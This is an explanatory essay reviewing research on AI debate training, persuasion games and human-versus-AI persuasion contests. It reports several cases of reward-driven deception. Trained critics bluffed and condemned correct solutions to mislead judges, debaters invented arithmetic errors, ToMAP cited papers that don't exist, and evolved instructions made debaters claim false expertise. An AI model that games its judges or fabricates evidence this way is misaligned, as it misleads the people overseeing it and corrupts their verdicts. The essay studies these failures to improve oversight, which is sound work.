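Only questions with known answers can show whether Bob has learned to find errors or to bluff. Combining the players' rewards can't show this, because Alice's and Bob's shares of the votes always add up to one. Matching players against earlier and later opponents, as Kenton and colleagues did, shows whether a player has changed, but Bob could beat an earlier Alice with either skill.

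### A critic that learned to bluff

Wells and colleagues ran such a check in 2026 and found that the critic had learned to mislead the judge. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to play generator and critic on the harder questions in MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same model as the players in another. They compared debate with two alternatives, a generator that faced the judge without a critic and a generator trained on an answer key. In the longer of their two debate formats, the critic objected, the generator replied, and the critic spoke again.

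The generator's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, generators trained in both debate formats scored between the lone generator and the one trained with the answer key, as the researchers had hoped. But in the longer format, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about fifty training steps, mainly because it had begun to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to agree with the generator in its first turn and then attack in its last, when the generator could no longer answer.

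The generator could keep improving under such a judge because the training algorithm compares each attempt with others at the same problem, in groups of eight. Suppose half the attempts in a group are correct, and the judge gives the correct ones an average score of 0.8 and the others 0.4. The group's average is 0.6, so the average correct attempt is 0.2 above it. If the critic's attacks push the scores down to 0.3 and 0.1, the group's average is 0.2 and the average correct attempt is still 0.1 above it. The generator learns more slowly but in the right direction. It stops learning from the judge if every attempt gets the same score.

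Kenton and colleagues saw something similar with their weakened judge. When they told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, he was vague at first and often missed obvious errors in Alice's solutions. Later in training, he frequently bluffed and invented arithmetic errors. The reward had led Alice to ignore instructions to deceive, but it didn't have that effect on Bob. The judge believed him and its verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob.

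Exploiting the judge doesn't always make the generator worse. Developers who only want the generator's solutions and discard the critiques might tolerate a dishonest critic. Wells and colleagues raise this possibility, though they also think the judge exploitation may be their most important finding. One reason for concern is that a single network plays both roles in Kenton and colleagues' set-up, so the model that solves the problems has also practised bluffing. Their experiments didn't test whether it also bluffs outside debates.

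### Why the two training experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two results to the problems each study used. The Qwen model could already solve most of its dataset before training, and could easily judge those solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, which weakened it and left room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and didn't need to weaken the players. They also updated all of the model's parameters.

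The difficulty of the problems also affects the critic's incentives. If two thirds of the solutions are correct, the critic has a real error to report in one debate out of three. If 95% are correct, that falls to one debate in twenty, and in the other nineteen the critic can gain votes only by misleading the judge. Easy problems therefore give the critic far more practice at deception than at finding errors. Hard problems will have the same effect as the generator masters them, so the advantage of a harder dataset may be temporary.

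Kenton and colleagues also limited Bob to 150 words, while the critic in Wells and colleagues' longer format had two turns and could write several hundred words in each. Nobody has varied the dataset, the models and the word limit one at a time, so it isn't clear which kept Kenton and colleagues' judge reliable.

Both experiments provide limited evidence. Wells and colleagues reported one random seed on one dataset, and had put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the lone generator. They suggested two rule changes that they had not tested: a large penalty for the critic if the generator can show that an objection is spurious, and closing statements that both players write at the same time. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, but debate then did no better than a generator alone.

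### Errors that a debater can steer towards

A judge who is right about nearly every claim can still decide nearly every debate wrongly if her few mistakes are predictable. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues (2026), makes a theoretical case that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. The judge therefore needs to be accurate on the claims an adversary can steer her to, and her average accuracy may be a poor guide to that.

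The prime-counting debate shows how this could happen. Suppose the judge firmly believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13, and makes no other mistakes. Alice claims a total of 169 primes, one more than the true figure. Every time she splits a range, she gives the correct count for the part without 91 and adds one to the count for the part with it. Bob can only challenge the false count, which leads him round by round to 91. The judge rules that 91 is prime, and Alice wins. This judge would be wrong about only one in a thousand numbers chosen at random, but she rules wrongly every time Alice uses this strategy.

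More rounds make this worse, because they give Alice more opportunities to steer. Random errors are easier to deal with. If three judges each misjudge a claim 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If all three judges believe that 91 is prime, their majority vote is no better than any one judge's opinion. Voudouris and colleagues therefore propose juries whose members have different biases. Asking the same model eight times, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces random variation in its votes but doesn't correct the mistakes it makes consistently.

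The example is harsher than most real debates because it gives Bob no way to recover. In a real debate, he could explain that 7 × 13 = 91, and a reasonable judge would change her mind. But as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

### Whether the opponent needs training

If training the critic to win causes the problem, one answer is not to train it. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, examined how much debate improves when the critic tries harder to win. It imitated training by selecting among samples. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some experiments, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model judged every branch of the resulting tree.

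Their method allowed them to increase the pressure on each player separately. Rank the 50 solutions by the judge's score, with 1 for the lowest and 50 for the highest. If a player draws n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the chance of ending up with the one ranked r is

P(r) = (r / 50)^n − ((r − 1) / 50)^n

The chance of choosing the judge's favourite solution rises from 2% with n = 1 to about 18% with n = 10. The critic likewise looks for the critique that lowers the solution's score most.

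On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting harder for the judge's approval raised the chosen solutions' win rate but made them less accurate. On grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic counteracted the decline on programming and proofs, and a randomly picked critic argument worked about as well as the most damaging of ten. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. Giving the generator a larger reasoning budget instead of a debate worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles but better on proofs.

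The effect varied by problem, which the overall averages don't show. Stronger selection for damaging critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, because the most damaging critiques contained a specific input on which the program failed. It made the result worse on one problem where even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input.

One of Gould and colleagues' examples shows that a counterexample can persuade the judge even when it is miscalculated. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps it takes to visit every point on a tree, starting from the centre. It used a formula fitted to the single sample answer in the question. In the weaker critique, the critic checked several small cases, which all seemed to match, and the judge was left leaning slightly towards the program. In the stronger critique, the critic used a tree with only a centre and two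 outer points, and claimed that the average is 4 steps while the formula gives 6. The judge's confidence in the program dropped to zero. The judge was right to reject the program, but the correct average is 5, not 4, because the first step reaches one outer point and getting from there to the other takes another 4 steps on average.

Gould and colleagues call their results on optimising the critic inconclusive. They used 28 problems, switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, and stopped before the generator had learned to beat an ordinary critique. Their method also can't detect the exploits that are most worrying in training. It selects the best argument for each problem separately, so it can't produce a habit that works on every problem, such as Alice's remarks in the voice of the judge.

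This limitation may explain why Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. A generator that trains against a fixed critic for thousands of steps has time to find the critic's blind spots. A critic that learns can correct them, but it also has time to find the judge's blind spots. For short or light training, a fixed critic seems safer because it offers much of the benefit without rewarding bluffing. The evidence on longer training comes from a few preliminary runs and favours a critic that learns.

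### Judges that are harder to fool

A better judge should make bluffing less effective. When Wells and colleagues used the stronger judge, the critic still learned to raise spurious objections, but the judge's verdicts worsened more gradually. Gould and colleagues let one of their judges reason before answering. This made the selected solutions more accurate when the generator worked alone, but made little difference when there was a critic.

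Debate also helps stronger judges less. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of players and judges on programming problems and grid puzzles, without training any of them. Debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and didn't help in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. In Wells and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, and with that judge debate had no clear advantage over a generator alone.

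The judge's approach matters as well as its ability. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to check, and that a judge gained nothing if it merely summarised that position. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that a model could sway a weakened judge with invented quotations until an opponent was allowed to reply.

Making a judge more resistant to persuasion can also make it resist correct arguments. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested how nine models responded when a persuader challenged their answers over three turns. The persuaders had instructions but no special training. GPT-4o (2024) initially answered 56% of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. After misleading arguments, it abandoned about half of its right answers, and its accuracy fell to 27%. After arguments for the correct answer, it gave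 up 85% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose to 94%.

GPT-4o was thus easy to mislead but even easier to correct. A judge trained only to resist persuasion would reject some of those corrections, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judge was too stubborn for Bob to learn how to convince it of the truth. A useful defence must make the judge reject more bad arguments without rejecting more good ones, so a test of it needs to include both.

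Varied juries address a different weakness, because a trick that works on one judge may fail on another. Carro and colleagues tested juries of already trained models and found that adding judges didn't significantly improve accuracy, though discussion helped when the judges were diverse. Their debaters argued fixed positions and couldn't adapt to the jury. A debater trained against a mixed jury would have an incentive to look for mistakes that most of the judges share, and models trained on much of the same text may share many.

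## The case for training persuasion by modelling the listener

In the games described so far, the reward for winning led some models to bluff. A persuader can also win by working out what a particular listener believes and which true statements would change her mind. In the town with the ferry, one resident may worry about tolls and another about storms that stop the boats. An advocate for the bridge could show the first the thirty-year costs and the second the record of cancelled crossings, without telling either anything false. On this view, a model can learn to persuade by practising on listeners, without learning to lie.

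Training persuasion by modelling the listener has a mathematical basis in economics, and several research groups have trained language models this way or similarly. The trained models became better at changing other models' stated opinions. It is less clear whether they did so by modelling the listener, and whether they stayed honest.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) how a persuader can influence a perfectly rational listener without lying to her. In their example, as in the Old Bailey games, the prosecutor wants a conviction and the judge wants the right verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if her estimate reaches 0.5.

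With no evidence, the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor orders a perfectly accurate test, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a worse test. Suppose it flags every guilty defendant but also flags innocent ones with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is

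0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and knows exactly how the test works.

The prosecutor can't change what the judge believes on average. Her belief rises to 0.5 for 60% of defendants and falls to 0 for the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, her starting belief. This property, called Bayes plausibility, holds for any test she interprets correctly. The prosecutor controls only how her beliefs spread around that average. A perfect test would raise her belief to 1 for the guilty, which is more certainty than a conviction requires. The prosecutor's test raises it only to 0.5, which is still enough to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent, instead of only the 30% who are guilty.

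A graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief shows why 60% is the maximum. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. A straight line from a payoff of 0 at belief 0 to a payoff of 1 at belief 0.5 has a height of 0.6 at the starting belief of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that, in general, the persuader's best payoff is the height, at the starting belief, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff graph.

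The best test depends on how sure the listener needs to be, and a persuader who misjudges this may achieve nothing. A stricter judge, who convicts only if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.6, would acquit everyone after the same test, because a flag raises her estimate only to 0.5. For her, the prosecutor should use a test that flags innocent defendants with probability 2/7, and she will then convict in 50% of cases.

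### How honest the prosecutor is

The prosecutor does not lie. He chooses the test before he knows the result, discloses how it works, and reports the outcome even when it goes against him. The judge is therefore correct when she concludes that a flagged defendant has an even chance of being guilty.

But he chose the test for its errors, and a persuader can be truthful without making the judge more accurate. If she acquits all 100 defendants without a test, she is right about 70 of them. With the test, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is again right about 70. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions instead of none, and 30 of the people convicted are innocent.

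Even this limited honesty depends on the prosecutor committing to report the result. If he could announce a flag whatever the test found, the announcement would carry no information, and he would deceive any judge who still relied on it. A chatbot normally makes no such commitment. It decides what to say after seeing the facts, and the listener can't inspect the rule it followed.

### Turning human arguments into training games

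Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built games on this theory. They took claims from four collections of human arguments, including the website debate.org and r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Where a discussion had no clearly stated claim, a model summarised it in one sentence. In each game, one model argues for the claim. A target model, told to update its beliefs rationally, rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7 and can ask questions. A game lasts either one round or three.

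The reward is the persuader's payoff from the target's final position, minus the payoff it would have expected given the target's initial beliefs. If a target moves from 4 to 5, the persuader gains one point. Cheng and You first tested existing models as persuaders, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. DeepSeek-R1 gained an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three. Over three rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.04 and GPT-4o gained 0.62.

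They then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller persuader, Llama 3.2 3B, on about 2,700 claims. Its only training partner was Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights stayed fixed. They tested it on that model and on two others, with these average gains over three rounds:

| Target | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
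| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

These figures are for PPO, one of two training algorithms Cheng and You tried; the other gave similar results. The persuader improved more against Mistral than against its training partner, but only slightly against Qwen. Cheng and You conclude that it had learned more than one model's quirks, which is reasonable, though small models may share many quirks. The choice of target made more difference than the training. The untrained 3B model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

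Some other results fit the theory, which predicts that persuasion works best on a listener who is close to changing her decision. Cheng and You found larger gains when the target's initial confidence in the claim was medium to high. Larger models also varied their messages more from round to round, which might mean they were adapting what they disclosed.

The average gains fit the theory less well. A rational listener's belief should, on average, stay where it started, yet all seven untrained persuaders raised average support on all four collections of claims in the three-round game. This doesn't strictly contradict the theory, because a rating is not a probability and the targets may have been too sceptical at the start. But the targets may also have failed to allow for hearing only one side. If so, the reward encouraged persuaders to exploit a credulous listener, which the theory was supposed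 to rule out.

### Predicting the listener's objections

In *ToMAP* (Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader), Han, Liu and You (2025) gave a persuader explicit information about its target. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else thinks. The persuader, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, first lists reasons someone might reject its claim. A small separate network uses the conversation so far to estimate how strongly the target agrees with three of these objections. The persuader receives the objections and the estimates before it writes its next argument.

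In an example about the US vice president, the persuader learns that the target is almost certain to agree that the country needs someone first in line for the presidency. The target is less sure that the vice president's casting vote in the Senate is important, so an objection based on that vote may be easier to overcome. The network correctly predicted a target's position on a five-level scale 60% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 20% for random guessing.

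Models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite. To correct for this, Han and colleagues had the target rate both from 0 to 4 and combined the ratings:

S = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

A target that rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 has a score, S, of 0.25. The main part of the reward for an argument is the rise in S divided by the largest possible rise. If S goes from 0.25 to 0.5, this part is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. If S falls, this part is the change in S divided by the starting score, so a drop from 0.25 to 0.125 gives −0.5. Smaller terms penalise repetition, excess length and bad formatting.

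The paper's most prominent result, a 39.4% relative gain, is over GPT-4o alone. After three turns each, ToMAP had raised the target's score by an average of 17.48 points out of 100, and GPT-4o by 12.54. ToMAP's advantage was 2.7% over DeepSeek-R1 and about 1% over Gemma 3 27B. Matching them is still notable for such a small model, although the larger models had no special training for the task.

These are averages over three targets and three collections of claims. Averaging over the claims alone gives a different picture:

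| Target | 3B model, untrained | 3B model, trained without listener information | ToMAP | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 16.5 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 12.9 | 22.6 | 24.2 | 31.4 |

ToMAP had a large lead only against the target it had trained with. Against Llama, the persuader trained without information about its listener did considerably better than ToMAP. Against Phi-4, ToMAP was barely more persuasive than the untrained model.

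Han and colleagues call the predictor of the target's attitudes crucial. A version of ToMAP trained with the list of objections but no attitude estimates averaged only 11.9 points on the training target, compared with 19.2 for the full version, so training with the estimates clearly helped. But the finished ToMAP still averaged 17.8 when the researchers gave it random estimates, and 19.1 when they gave it the target's true attitudes. Training with the estimates made ToMAP more persuasive, but mostly for some reason other than its ability to use them in conversation.

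ToMAP's arguments changed in ways that suggest more attention to the other side. GPT-4o labelled the strategies in each argument, and ToMAP appealed to common ground and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model. It relied less on rhetoric, authority and what other people think. It also made more use of "gradual concession", Han and colleagues' term for getting the target to accept a mild point before raising a more controversial one. (A concession usually means granting a point that the target holds.) When arguing that people overvalue productivity, for instance, ToMAP called the target's arguments valid and then made a case for balance.

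ToMAP also kept producing new arguments, while a persuader trained with plain reinforcement learning increasingly repeated itself and stopped making progress in longer conversations. After ten turns, ToMAP was 10.6 points ahead.

Another way to make a persuader adapt is to give it an opponent that adapts too. In *Battling against Tough Resister*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a persuader and a resister together in a system called GAIA. On each side, a small model picks a strategy and a larger one writes the message. The resister's reward is the negative of the persuader's. GAIA succeeded in 69% of price negotiations, 64% of conversations with a simulated author of hate speech and 56% of appeals for charity. Each rate was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier system.

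Wang and colleagues removed GAIA's parts one at a time on the first two tasks. Success fell by 5 to 6 points without the adaptive resister, and by 2 to 3 points without the step in which the persuader reasons about the resister's emotions and goals. Like ToMAP's result with random estimates, this suggests that practising against a responsive opponent matters more than explicitly modelling the opponent's mind.

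### What these rewards do to honesty

None of these rewards depends on whether the persuader's statements are true. In early runs of ToMAP, the persuader cited scientific papers that didn't exist and claimed that the target already agreed. Han and colleagues reduced this behaviour by changing the instructions and the reward, but they describe these fixes as heuristic, not fundamental safeguards.

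In Cheng and You's games, the target is told that the persuader uses information objectively, but the persuader's reward depends only on the target's rating. An invented figure would therefore receive the same reward as a real one if the target believed it. In one sample dialogue, DeepSeek-R1 argues that society is too hard on physical violence compared with other kinds of harm. It cites a university study with an exact difference in sentence length, and a German school programme that supposedly reduced the stigma of bullying by 40%.

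Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, let honest and dishonest strategies compete directly. They evolved the model's debating instructions without changing its weights. They began with 35 short instructions, five in each of seven categories: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and deliberately inept persuasion. These included requests for statistics or logical deduction, as well as blunt instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data".

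Reedi and colleagues tested the instructions against each other in debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. They used a Swiss tournament, which pairs entrants with similar records, so six rounds are enough to rank 35 entrants. Each pair debated four times, to cover both answers and both speaking orders. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the worse half of each category, except in the inept category, where they discarded the better half to check that the selection was working. A model then wrote new instructions based on the survivors. They repeated this for 20 generations.

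In a run with the smallest model, rationality led for most of the run, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. Of the original five dishonest instructions, "You invent data" had by far the lowest rating, and neither it nor "You lie" is among those that Reedi and colleagues show from the fifth generation. Another told the debater to exaggerate its qualifications, and its descendants replaced the others. By the twentieth generation, all five instructions told the debater to present itself as a leading authority and mention specific achievements, and most also told it to stress that experts agreed.

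A language model in a reading-comprehension debate has no such achievements, so it has to invent some to follow these instructions. These lies may be more effective than invented facts about the story, because the opponent has read the story and can contradict false claims about it, but has no evidence about the debater's career. The judge was also poorly equipped to resist, since it had to answer with a single character, without writing out any reasoning.

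Even so, Reedi and colleagues found that instructions with higher ratings tended to produce more accurate verdicts on new questions. The correlation was 0.89 in one set of runs, but it covered all the categories, including a deliberately inept one that may account for part of it. Both debaters also followed the same instruction. If both claim to be experts, the claims may cancel out and leave the judge to compare the evidence, whereas a lone persuader has no opponent to cancel its claims.

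Reedi and colleagues mainly compared rewarding persuasion with rewarding truth. In the truth version, they rewarded two instructions jointly when the judge chose the correct answer. They measured the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones. With the smallest model and only three training questions, the gap was 11.67 points for truth and −2.27 for persuasion, a difference of 13.94. Persuasion did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. With 100 questions, the largest difference was about 3 points, and truth did better with one of the three models.

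A method can have a small gap between training and test accuracy and still be inaccurate. One that scores 60% on both sets has no gap, but one that scores 80% in training and 70% on new questions is more useful. Reedi and colleagues report that rewarding persuasion often did as well as or better than rewarding truth on new questions. But the reward wasn't the only difference between the two versions. In the truth version, the model that wrote new instructions also had to write them in pairs and make them more truth-seeking. Reedi and colleagues also warn against rewarding persuasion alone, since it can encourage deception.

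### Training the listener

If persuaders can't be relied on to stay honest, the listener needs to tell good arguments from bad ones. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduces a method for this called persuasion-balanced training.

To create training examples, they had two small models discuss trivia questions and explored several ways each conversation could go. A persuader's turn could appeal to logic, emotion or credibility, and a listener's turn could be accepting or resistant. The alternatives form a tree of up to four turns, and each turn gets a score:

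score = (1 if the turn gives the correct answer, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies to it

In one example, two models discuss who is the only singer to have recorded three James Bond themes. The first suggests Paul McCartney, but the second disagrees and insists on the correct answer, Shirley Bassey. Two of the three alternative replies that follow are also correct, so the second model's turn scores 3, with one point for its own answer and one for each correct reply. If it had accepted McCartney, its turn would have scored 0. Because the replies count, a turn can earn credit for steering the conversation towards the right answer without stating it.

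Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train models on pairs of alternative turns. Examples of rightly resisting were more common than examples of rightly giving way, so they discarded some of the resisting examples to balance the two. The data came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters but also worked for training a 70-billion-parameter model.

After balanced training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 adopted misinformation 38 percentage points less often and stopped abandoning its answers when someone merely asked if it was sure. Training only to resist persuasion also improved both behaviours, but the resulting models did poorly on a test that mixed good and bad persuasion. Balanced training raised average accuracy on that test from 49% to 64% across three models.

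Balanced training also made models better at working together. When the large Llama discussed questions with the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy varied by 8.7 points depending on which model spoke first, because the weaker model often talked the stronger one out of a correct answer. After balanced training, the order made little difference, and average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

The trained models changed their answers mainly when they considered the alternative more likely than their own, and the other speaker's apparent confidence mattered less. This should help against a persuader that bluffs about its expertise, but only if the listener knows enough to judge which answer is more likely. A judge who cannot see the story under discussion may find both answers equally plausible. The persuaders in the training data also followed fixed instructions, and none had trained against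 such a listener.

### From model listeners to people

It is largely unknown whether these results carry over to people, because the targets were models. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to read dialogues and judge whether the target had changed its opinion sensibly. These readers approved of the direction of the change in 77% of cases after the first round and 85% after the third. Llama's reactions therefore seem plausible to observers, but the observers may not have been persuaded themselves. Wang and colleagues' human raters also judged finished conversations.

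The results with models give reasons for doubt. The same untrained persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama, and ToMAP's advantage shrank or disappeared with unfamiliar targets. People probably differ from all these models more than the models differ from one another. According to Cheng and You, Durmus and colleagues found in 2024 that models' ratings of how persuasive arguments are did not correlate well with people's.

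The targets' opinions are also unlike a person's. Han and colleagues instructed their targets to oppose the claim at the start, whereas a resident who opposes the bridge may work on the ferry or have neighbours who would resent her for changing sides. ToMAP's persuader also had an advantage in anticipating objections, because it and its training target belong to the same model family. Han and colleagues checked that its predicted objections resembled those of three target models, but did not compare them with people's objections. Models that play particular people might be closer substitutes, but researchers would first have to show that these models respond as those people do.

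A direct test would compare how far a persuader shifts people's attitudes before and after its training. Researchers would also need to check its factual claims, since it could shift attitudes further either by choosing true statements better or by making up more convincing claims.

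## The case for using contests with humans to measure a hazard

Some researchers run persuasion games with people to find out how much influence a model could exert if someone used it to persuade. Safety engineers call a capacity to cause harm a hazard, and distinguish it from a risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is. A tank of petrol is the same hazard whether or not anyone smokes near it. On this view, these games measure a hazard, and regulators would like to know its size before anyone exploits it. Some developers include this hazard in their risk thresholds.

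Measuring a hazard calls for a different experiment from debate training. The model doesn't have to be right, and the target doesn't have to end up better informed. Researchers want to see the most the model can do, so they give it the instructions that have worked best so far. They need people as targets, since models are a poor guide to how people react. They also need skilled human persuaders for comparison, because a campaign can already hire those. If the best canvasser in the ferry town moves residents by 7 points, a chatbot that also moves them by 7 only saves the campaign money, but one that moves them by 13 is more persuasive than anyone the campaign could have hired.

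### From formal debate to ordinary conversation

The first well-known contests were formal debates. IBM's Project Debater, which Slonim and colleagues described in *An autonomous debating system* (2021), searched a large collection of text for relevant claims, grouped them by theme and gave short speeches in a live public debate against a person. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) object that IBM's format was very short, not used in any tournament and aimed at a lay audience.

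Their own system, DeepDebater, is built for American policy debate, a school and college format with eight speeches, cross-examination and specialist judges. Groups of model agents search more than three million pieces of evidence from past tournaments, draft arguments and criticise one another's drafts. Five coaches, each with over ten years' experience, rated three of its arguments and three written by people on the same topic, without knowing which were which. They gave DeepDebater's arguments 4.32 out of 5 for quality and the human ones 3.65. DeepDebater also scored higher for factual accuracy and for summarising its evidence faithfully.

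The coaches rated only parts of a case. A Gemini model judged the full debates, which were simulated against cases that people had written in advance, and DeepDebater won 17 of 20. Roush and colleagues also gave the same 20 transcripts to GPT-4.1 and reported a win rate of 83%, which is impossible with one verdict per debate. The coaches' ratings are reasonable evidence that a model can prepare good debate material. They don't support calling it "superpersuasive", because nobody measured whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

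*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions directly. In 600 short online debates, participants argued with either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about the participant. According to press coverage quoted in a reader's comment on Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person when neither had this information. When both had it, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how much further GPT-4 moved people's opinions.

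Personalising arguments made little difference in a much larger British experiment, with more than 42,000 participants and 19 models, described in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). The earlier result had suggested that the main danger was a model that tailors its case to personal data, but this later evidence suggests otherwise.

The human opponents in such studies were mostly ordinary people, and the models often only matched them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites an analysis by Hölbling and colleagues that pooled seven studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Researchers had to find better human persuaders to learn whether a model persuades better than a well-funded campaign already can.

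### How the 2026 contests worked

Hackenburg and colleagues set out to do this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They published the results in June 2026 and revised them in November. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, which had a total of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets.

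The 295 human persuaders came from several groups. Random laypeople were members of an online research panel. Selected laypeople came from the same panel but had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had competed at world-championship level, and each held about five practice conversations before the first experiment. The professional canvassers, 19 of whom took part in the attitude experiment, worked for a British firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. Expert persuaders could also win cash bonuses of £1,000.

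The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For the attitude experiments, the researchers told every model to focus on providing information, the strategy that had worked best in their earlier research.

When a target arrived, software randomly assigned her to an AI, a human persuader or the neutral control chat. If targets had chosen their own partners, those who change their minds more easily might have preferred the AI and made it look more persuasive. The researchers didn't tell targets whether their partner was a person.

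Each conversation concerned one of ten policy stances, such as keeping the monarchy or banning social media for under-16s. Every stance mentioned a drawback. For example, the monarchy stance included the words "even if it costs taxpayers and keeps an unelected head of state". A target's attitude was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100. The target could leave after her second turn, and the conversation stopped after ten.

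The researchers estimated each group's effect with a model of this form:

attitude after = attitude before + issue + group + earlier conversations + persuader + target + chance

The group term is the main result and measures how far a type of persuader moved attitudes compared with the control chat. The persuader term accounts for some individuals being more persuasive than others. Without it, a thousand conversations by 19 canvassers would count as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about canvassers, and the result would look more certain than it is.

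About 4 to 5% of the matched targets left before giving a final rating. In the first two experiments, fewer targets left the AI and control conversations than the human ones. This could distort the comparison if the people who left were unusually easy or hard to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the AI's lead under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, and the lead stayed above zero.

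### How far each side moved attitudes

AI was more persuasive than every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Main preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Four-round tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competitive debating, practice conversations | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Careers in canvassing, a week with the issues | 5.9 |

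The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points relative to the control chat. The AI's lead over them was 5.9 points, so its total effect was about 12.8 points, nearly twice theirs. Selecting people through a tournament closed about a third of the gap between random laypeople and AI. The canvassers' long experience seems to have given them no advantage over the tournament winners, but this comparison is rough because the two groups were in different experiments with partly different models.

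The researchers next tried coaching. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the details from the June version of the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*. Forty-three elite debaters returned and received a tool for chatting with the AI that had beaten them and reading its instructions. They could also look through their earlier conversations, see how far each had moved the target, and check what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters improved, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

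This was a demanding comparison in most respects, but the rules of the chat also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so persuaders couldn't paste in prepared paragraphs as a real campaigner could. They also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers usually speak to people, but here they had to write, which meant they couldn't use their voices or presence to persuade.

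### Donations to charity

Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research found no reliable link between how much AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. Their fourth experiment therefore tested behaviour by giving each target a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation.

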